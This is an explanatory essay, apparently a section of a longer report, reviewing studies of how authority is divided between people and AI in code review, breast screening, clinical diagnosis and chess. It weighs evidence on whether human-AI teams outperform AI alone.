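The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and humans continued to approve about half of pull requests without comment.

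These percentages conceal how much reviewing people still did. Combined with the growth in volume, they give the following approximate picture for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

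People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The agents had increased the amount of code faster than the company had added reviewers.

A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may have read it carefully or may have approved it quickly to clear a queue. Where people did comment, they do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

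Quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The results could mean that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, that many human reviews had been unnecessary, or that problems had not yet appeared.

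The study cannot show whether a human reviewer still improves on an AI reviewer working alone. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, but it did not choose them at random. If it chose the simplest ones, they would cause fewer problems than the others even if human review were valuable.

Automatic approval goes further than approval without reading because it also removes the reviewer's formal authority. Managers had the power to choose who makes approval decisions, and they gave those decisions to software because people could not keep up.

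Developers disagree about how much code review people should still do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the first position to its limit by instructing its agents that humans must not review code. This rule removes people's authority over individual code changes, but people at the company can still revise it.

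## Medical diagnosis and screening: who gives the final reading

Breast screening has a bottleneck much like the one in code review. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although most scans show no cancer and radiologists are in short supply. AI could sort the scans so that radiologists spend more of their time on the suspicious ones. Researchers who study diagnosis have mostly tried a different arrangement, in which a doctor and an AI system work on the same patient and the doctor gives the final answer.

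### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

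In the AI group, software first analysed each mammogram and gave it a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read scans with a high score. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The radiologists then decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. At least one of them read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

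An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If 100 scans normally take 200 readings, a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 scans in 100 went to two radiologists and the other 88 to one.

The researchers decided how many readings each risk score called for, and the software applied that rule to each woman. Radiologists kept formal authority over whom to recall. But most scans no longer had a second radiologist who could disagree with the first, and the remaining radiologist could see what the AI had marked.

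### More cancers found, about as many missed

With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did.

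The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many cancers lie behind these percentages:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Since the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. The other group therefore probably had similar cancers to most of the additional ones, but they had not yet caused symptoms. Finding these cancers early may help some women, while others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

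The characteristics of the interval cancers are more encouraging. Fewer in the AI group were invasive (75, compared with 89), and fewer were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38, compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only, because the numbers are small.

### What the missing AI-alone arm leaves open

No group in the trial left the recall decision to the AI alone, so the trial cannot show synergy. It also cannot rule out that the radiologists sometimes made the result worse by dismissing findings the software had correctly marked. Because the trial tested the sorting and the marking together, how much each contributed is unknown.

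Even the comparison with people is unusual, because the AI group had fewer radiologists per scan than the standard group. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that, in a Danish screening population, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, while two readers, with a third opinion when they disagreed, detected 73.9%. If a second reader adds about as much in Sweden, the AI had to make up for a loss of up to ten percentage points in detection on the scans that only one radiologist read before it could improve on the standard group.

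*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports how AI performed alone on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is ten more recalls and about two more cancers per 1,000 women, a slightly better yield than the first reader's one cancer per seven recalls. The AI was also more sensitive than the readers' final joint decision, but this comparison does not include radiologists who used the AI.

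Screening programmes can also add AI without removing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists first read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI could not recall anyone itself, but if its risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It saves no readings, so it does not ease the shortage of radiologists.

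### Doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

Trials of diagnosis more often include all three arms. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work on up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

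The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers entered the cases with a carefully written prompt. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that was, at least by this measure, much better at diagnosis than they were.

A year later, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and grading with 70 other physicians to test whether a more structured way of working would help. Physicians had to paste the whole case into a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions. The AI analysed the case and produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with a short criticism of each. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could revise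 after seeing it.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The first row gives medians and the others give averages. The abstract of the second trial reports 90% for AI alone, which appears to be the median. Both groups in that trial clearly did better than physicians without AI, which is augmentation. Neither group scored above the AI alone, so there is no sign of synergy. They also didn't score significantly below it, but with only 30 AI answers to six cases, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

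A similar pattern appears when physicians plan treatment. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

The grading may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Only four of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for the diagnoses considered and the evidence listed. A language model can fill in every part of such a form in seconds, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may know more than they write down.

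"AI alone" also needs some qualification in these trials, because people did a good deal of work before the AI started. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided which findings belonged in the summary. Automatic chess engines similarly relied on human work in their opening books.

### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

Microsoft has tested an AI system that does some of this earlier work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate AI system holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

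The Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate each step. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic as the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests.

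Microsoft published a larger version of the study in Science on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the very hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

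These results compare the AI with people. In the 2025 version, the researchers barred the physicians from using language models, and the published study has no results for physicians who used MAI-DxO. The study therefore shows a large lead for the AI over individual physicians but doesn't show what a physician would add to it. If the physician's and the AI's errors on the hard cases were unrelated, only the physician would be right in about 6 cases out of 100 and only the AI in about 53, so a physician with the final say would risk lowering accuracy by overruling the AI often.

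The hard cases also favour the AI in some ways. The physicians in the 2025 version were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and none of the patients were healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that was not there. The first limitation applies less to the emergency cases, because generalists see such patients regularly. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

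Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study as described won't test physicians and MAI-DxO working together either.

### Who should answer first

Doctors may anchor on the first answer they encounter, giving it too much weight, whether it is the AI's or their own. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two orders. They found a three-point advantage for letting the AI go first, but the margin of error ranged from about two points in favour of the doctor going first to nearly eight in favour of the AI.

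On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). This was one of several comparisons in an exploratory trial, so it needs confirmation. But the result makes sense if the AI is the better diagnostician, because leaning towards its answer would then help more often than it hurts.

Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores on those four points rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. These changes added up to about 102 points gained and 13 lost. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come simply from taking a second look.

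Anchoring also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to form an independent opinion but did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The 3% is surprisingly low given that those physicians could see the AI's list while writing their own, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

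*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found, in simulations with eight models, that a doctor's stated reasoning can make the AI's advice better or worse. An AI that has already read the doctor's diagnosis is less useful as a second opinion because it is more likely to repeat the doctor's mistake. The doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation, as the quiz teams did when one of their AIs repeated their wrong answer. A hospital could avoid this by having the doctor and the AI each record an opinion before seeing the other's.

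### Why doctors with AI fall short of the AI

Anchoring on a first opinion can explain part of the shortfall. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with an AI system more accurate than they were, but they improved only slightly because they followed the AI when it was wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect AI suggestion.

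A doctor who always followed the AI would score exactly as well as it does, so following its mistakes cannot explain why a doctor does worse than the AI. The doctor must do worse because they sometimes depart from good advice or never receive it. Anchoring on one's own opinion could cause such departures, and the better final decisions of the AI-first group in the trial by Everett and colleagues are some evidence for this.

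*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with results from 2026) provides the most direct evidence of doctors discounting good advice. In the study, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for real cases that generalists had sent to specialists for advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance. Physicians scored higher for including the right actions and leaving out the wrong ones, and errors that could do serious harm counted more.

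Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems alone. One reason, seen in the chat records, is that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included these recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it.

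That calculation shows possible synergy, but it has the same weakness as the near-oracle in the chess simulation. It adds only the recommendations that specialists had rated as appropriate. Physicians did not have those ratings and would have had to recognise and reject the bad advice themselves. However, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors by the AI systems in the study were omissions rather than bad recommendations, so physicians could probably have accepted more of the AI's advice without much risk.

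Some physicians with access to GPT-5.4 never used it. Those who used AI outscored those who did not by a wider margin than the one between the assigned groups, but they chose to use it and may have differed in other ways.

Goh and colleagues emphasise lack of training as the explanation, and suggest that physicians who learned to write better prompts might do better. In their trial, GPT-4 raised the scores of physicians who used such tools more than once a month by five points, while those with less experience gained nothing. But with only 25 physicians per group, the margin of error runs from a 7-point loss to a 16-point gain, so this is very weak evidence for their explanation.

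The second trial offers more support, though for giving the AI better instructions rather than for training as such. The physicians received only a brief demonstration, but the system required them to enter the whole case and the AI to comment on their reasoning. They gained seven to ten points, compared with two in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit this to the design. The physicians were also more used to AI, which may have contributed. About 9% had never used a generative AI tool, while 16% of those in the earlier trial had never used the specific tool it tested.

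Wu and colleagues found that physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages per case on average, and that the number of messages did not predict their scores, so skill in conversation may not have been the main problem. The physicians who left out good advice had already received it, so better prompts would not have helped them there. They needed a way to tell which advice to accept, or a reason to check each recommendation before leaving it out.

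### Unaided skill after long use

These trials all test doctors in a session or two, but a hospital may use the same AI system for years. If doctors become worse at finding disease without it, they will also become less likely to notice what it misses, and there will be less reason to have a human on the team.

Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software.

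Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The difference is six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors found no adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found some.

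AI use may not have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of it. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies without AI and a small number of experienced doctors, and it is too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

The fall may also reflect attention more than skill. A doctor who is used to the software highlighting growths may search less carefully when it is off, but could still recognise an adenoma when looking straight at it. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but researchers cannot tell the two apart by counting adenomas.

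## When a team beats its AI member alone, and for how long

In the diagnosis trials, doctors with AI tended to do better than doctors alone but no better than the AI alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across many kinds of task. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

### How the meta-analysis measured synergy

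The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If teams average 78 points, the better partner averages 80 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about −0.2. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

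The pooled effect for augmentation, which compares the team with the human alone, was 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). The effect for synergy, which compares the team with whichever partner did better alone, was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better partner alone.

Their supplement also compares the team with the AI alone, whether or not the AI was the better partner:

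| Results included | Number | Team against the better partner | Team against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |

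When the AI is the weaker partner, a team's win over it is little evidence that working together helps, because a person who ignored the AI would beat it too. The last row is a better test because the AI is the stronger partner, and those teams did clearly worse than their AI alone.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. Of 315 results from decision tasks that researchers scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) showed synergy.

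Relative to the better partner working alone, teams did significantly better at creating content than at making decisions. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives summarising social media posts as an example of creating content, and classifying deepfakes and forecasting demand as examples of decision tasks. But with only 34 results, the gain in creative work could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the partners can divide creative tasks, with the human handling the parts that need insight and the AI filling in the routine parts.

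In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, both partners answered the whole question and the human picked the final answer. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI sorted the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to people. The team was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote without it.

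### Why the stronger partner matters

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
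| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them give it the same accuracy in both tasks. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 22 of them: 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. The researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

The scores in the last column appear to come from people who also saw warnings about the difficult groups, such as a warning that the AI was right only 20% of the time on one type of review. The warnings helped with some of the birds. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not.

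The warnings did not make people more accurate on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But each review was either genuine or fake, so people could have reversed the AI's answer on the kinds of review it usually got wrong. Following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing it on the difficult ones would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes. The team therefore failed to beat the AI partly because people did not use the warnings, and partly because they were poor at spotting fakes.

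Campagner and colleagues found the same link between synergy and which partner is stronger in seven clinical datasets. The three with synergy were the three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI before seeing its answer, although in one of them the lead was only about one percentage point. The researchers call the failure in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

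Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four data sets deferred too little to the AI. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who began with the right answer kept it 86% of the time, compared with 69% in the three data sets that showed synergy. But when the AI was right, clinicians who began with the wrong answer kept it 66% of the time, compared with 37%. Clinicians in the four data sets overruled the AI rightly 1,019 times and wrongly 1,339 times. The clinicians in all seven studies gave their own answer first, which may have made them more attached to it.

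### Studies of newer AI systems

The 2024 meta-analysis covers few experiments with large language models and none with current ones, but its average synergy effect rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The same researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a synthesis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

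The results were nearly the same as before, with augmentation at 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so the upward trend did not continue. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a test of the AI alone. Synergy was greater where people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), which fits the earlier explanation of why creative work went better. But the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. The synthesis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually take months or years to appear, so most of the AI systems in it are well behind today's best.

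Most of these experiments may also be too short to show what a practised team can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, people answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people were told the right answers.

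The synergy effect was 0.30 when people saw both the right answers and the AI's explanations, compared with −0.31 when they saw only the explanations. The first figure is based on only 24 results, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Feedback could explain the difference, because people cannot learn when an AI is wrong if nobody tells them. But none of the experiments compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

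Conversation may also help a team beat its AI member. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama raised them by 16. That puts the teams at roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, higher than either the people or the model alone.

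People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. But a conversation may also give the AI a second attempt at a question, or more information about where its reasoning went wrong. An experimenter could separate this from the person's contribution by letting the AI revise its answers alone, as often as it did in the conversations.

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different questions and different AI systems, so the ability to reply may not be the only reason the results differed.

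### Guessing a hidden word

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of synergy. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. A new player normally took over each round and saw the best earlier guess. The researchers ran 200 games of each type, with 503 people in total.

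In mixed games, the computer assigned each round at random to a person or to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. People did not know that an AI might be playing. The researchers averaged the best score from each round over all rounds. An exact match would have scored about 202.

| Who played | Average best score |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

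All-human groups scored lower than the mixed groups but higher than Gemini alone. They improved late and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was mainly that they reached that level sooner.

Gemini tended to get stuck when it played alone. It stayed close to the best guess so far in 99% of rounds, even if that guess had a low score. Only 37% of the words in a typical solo game were distinct, compared with 58% in games that mixed Gemini and people. People tried more distant words when the score was low, which gave Gemini better places to search. Gemini scored much higher in mixed games than alone, while people scored about the same with Gemini as with other people.

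Li and colleagues tried giving Gemini different instructions and making its output more random, but neither helped Gemini on its own. Two different AI systems together did better than either alone, so some of the benefit came from having different kinds of players. A later AI that searched more widely might get that benefit without people.

The game also removed one of the main difficulties of working together, which is judging whether the person or the AI has the better idea. Each player had full control of ten guesses, and the scoring then determined which guess to pass on. Someone choosing between two diagnoses or two chess moves usually has no such score.

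### Human, cyborg and AI periods

If the stronger partner largely determines whether a team gains, then an AI that keeps improving should eventually outgrow its human partner. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, describe this as a sequence of three periods:

| Period | Who does best | Examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | People clearly outperform AI | High-level decisions in organisations |
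| Cyborg | Teams outperform both people alone and AI alone | Programming, visual art, trading |
| AI | AI outperforms people, and teams do about as well as AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

In the AI period, people contribute almost nothing or make the result worse. Fields reach each period at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it. Kulveit and Hadshar think cyborg periods could matter a great deal even if they are short, because people working with AI would be more powerful than before and would still make important decisions about how to use it.

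The 2024 meta-analysis fits part of this account. Teams gained on tasks where people were stronger than the AI and lost where the AI was stronger, as one would expect if the results came from fields at different stages. But the meta-analysis compared different tasks and did not follow any one task as its AI improved. In the simulated chess partnerships, the team lost its advantage as one player became stronger and the human-like player stayed the same. That is better evidence for the sequence, though it comes from only one simulation.

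The yearly figures are also inconclusive. Synergy rose between 2020 and 2023, whereas it should have fallen if all fields were moving towards the AI period together. But researchers chose different tasks and AI systems each year, so the rise doesn't show that any particular team improved.

### The option of always accepting the AI's move

One commenter on the essay objects that a person and an AI together can't be weaker than the same AI alone, since the person can always play the AI's suggested move. This is correct about the best result available to the team.

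However, it does not show that the team has an advantage. A team that always accepts the AI's move plays exactly as well as the AI, which is what Kulveit and Hadshar expect in the AI period. The person then has formal but not effective authority. The team can do better than the AI only if the person rejects some of its moves, which can also make the team do worse.

Another comment replies that good human advice may be too rare to recognise. Suppose a person has a better move than the AI in one position out of 1,000 and always notices when she does. If she also wrongly thinks she has a better move in 1% of the other positions, she will overrule the AI rightly once and wrongly about ten times. If each wrong decision to overrule loses as much as a right one gains, the team does better than the AI alone only if she makes this mistake in fewer than about one in 1,000 of the other positions.

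Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a related result for yes-or-no questions. They assume that both partners give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident partner, will do worse than even the weaker partner in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same partner.

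The exception is to follow one partner unless the other is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 95. The AI could disagree in just six of these cases, including all five that the doctor got wrong. The doctor would then be wrong to overrule the AI in five of those six cases. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that such rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues point out that partners can do better if they learn from past cases which of them tends to be right when they disagree.

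People can also make the team worse without deliberately rejecting the AI's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines the AI's estimate with her own but doesn't realise that both rely on some of the same evidence, so she counts that evidence twice.

Suppose she knows 40 facts about some quantity and estimates it by averaging them. Each fact gives the true value plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. The AI averages a larger or smaller number of facts, a quarter of which she also knows. She combines the two estimates, weighting each by the number of facts behind it, as if none of the facts were shared. The table gives the expected squared error, multiplied by 1,000. Her error alone is 25.

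| Facts the AI has | AI alone | Team that counts shared facts twice | Team with the best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 120 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

The team does better than the AI alone until the AI has about 109 facts. After that, the AI does better alone, even though the team's estimate keeps improving. When the AI has 160 facts, they include all 40 that its human teammate has, and the best she can do is accept its estimate.

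The person could have accepted the AI's estimate all along, but she has no reason to, because she thinks her own still adds something. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do better if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. When the person and the AI share enough of their evidence, there is no period in which the team does best. A person who learned how much evidence they shared could keep the team ahead for longer, but only while she had evidence that the AI lacked.

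### Where the next dollar should go

Even a person who always accepts the AI's answer takes time and usually costs money. One comment on the essay therefore proposes comparing people and AI on a fixed budget, for example by asking how $1,000 for a project should be split between human work and AI.

In the human period, a team gets the best result by spending its whole budget on people. In the cyborg period, it does best by splitting the budget between people and AI, and it would still spend some on each even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, it does best by spending everything on AI, because even the first dollar for human work would be better spent on AI.

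Beating an AI that is given the team's whole budget is harder than beating the team's AI member alone. Suppose an AI with $500 of computing scores 80 points, and adding $500 of expert help raises the score to 84. The team beats that AI, but if the AI would score 86 with $1,000 of computing, the expert's fee would have been better spent on computing. If the extra computing would raise the score only to 81, hiring the expert was the right choice.

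Whether a team beats its AI member alone can depend on the budget. A budget of $10 may be too small to buy any useful human help. With $1 million, the AI may already have all the computing it can use, so an expert could be the only way to improve the result. It also depends on which expert is available and how much they charge.

The test has some gaps, which the comment partly acknowledges. In the AI period, an AI may still need people to tell it what they want, and it is unclear whether this counts as part of the work. A hospital may also want a doctor to take responsibility for a decision, even if the doctor does not make it more accurate.

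### Chess on a budget

Kulveit and Hadshar say that chess went through a cyborg period and is now in the AI period. One commenter asks for evidence that people no longer contribute. The main reply is a guess that a team would gain more from spending $1 million on computing than from its top human player. Neither side cites a match that tested this. According to the reply, engine ratings usually come from tournaments on equal hardware, so they are hard to compare with the ratings of teams that choose their own computers.

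Time limits affect whether a team beats its engine alone, because a person's thinking uses up the clock. In a blitz game with a few seconds per move, a person can seldom check much of the engine's choice, and checking leaves the engine less time to calculate. Extra computing almost certainly helps more than a person at that speed. With an hour or more per game, as in most freestyle tournaments, people had time to compare lines and direct the engines' analysis.

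The 2014 freestyle results suggest that teams may still have had a small lead over engines, about 30 rating points, but they are also consistent with no lead. Teams also often had more hardware. If a second computer could have raised an engine's rating by 30 points, buying one would have been as good as adding a human partner, and probably cheaper. So even if adding a person still improved the same engine's results in 2014, chess at that speed may already have been in the AI period by the budget test.

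In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, so a person can think without taking much time away from the engine's analysis. Extra computing also seems to help less. In Edwards's long game against Osipov, five days or more of engine analysis per move still didn't show which of a dozen moves was best. A human plan has the best chance of helping more than another computer would under these conditions.

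But Edwards reportedly spent thousands of hours trying to win that game, and it was a draw. At $10 an hour, 2,000 hours would pay for $20,000 of computing. An engine with that much extra hardware would probably have drawn too, since nearly all games at this level are draws. If neither more human work nor more computing changes the result, the budget test can't show which is worth more, only that both players could have spent less.

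## Why a division of authority holds or changes

People's preferences or a rule may keep a division of authority in place. An update to the AI can disrupt a division that worked, and an organisation may gain by changing how authority is divided. In correspondence chess, people kept formal authority over every move, while managers at one software company handed some of their code approvals to software.

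### When a better model makes the team worse

People learn when to trust an AI system by working with it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it on them.

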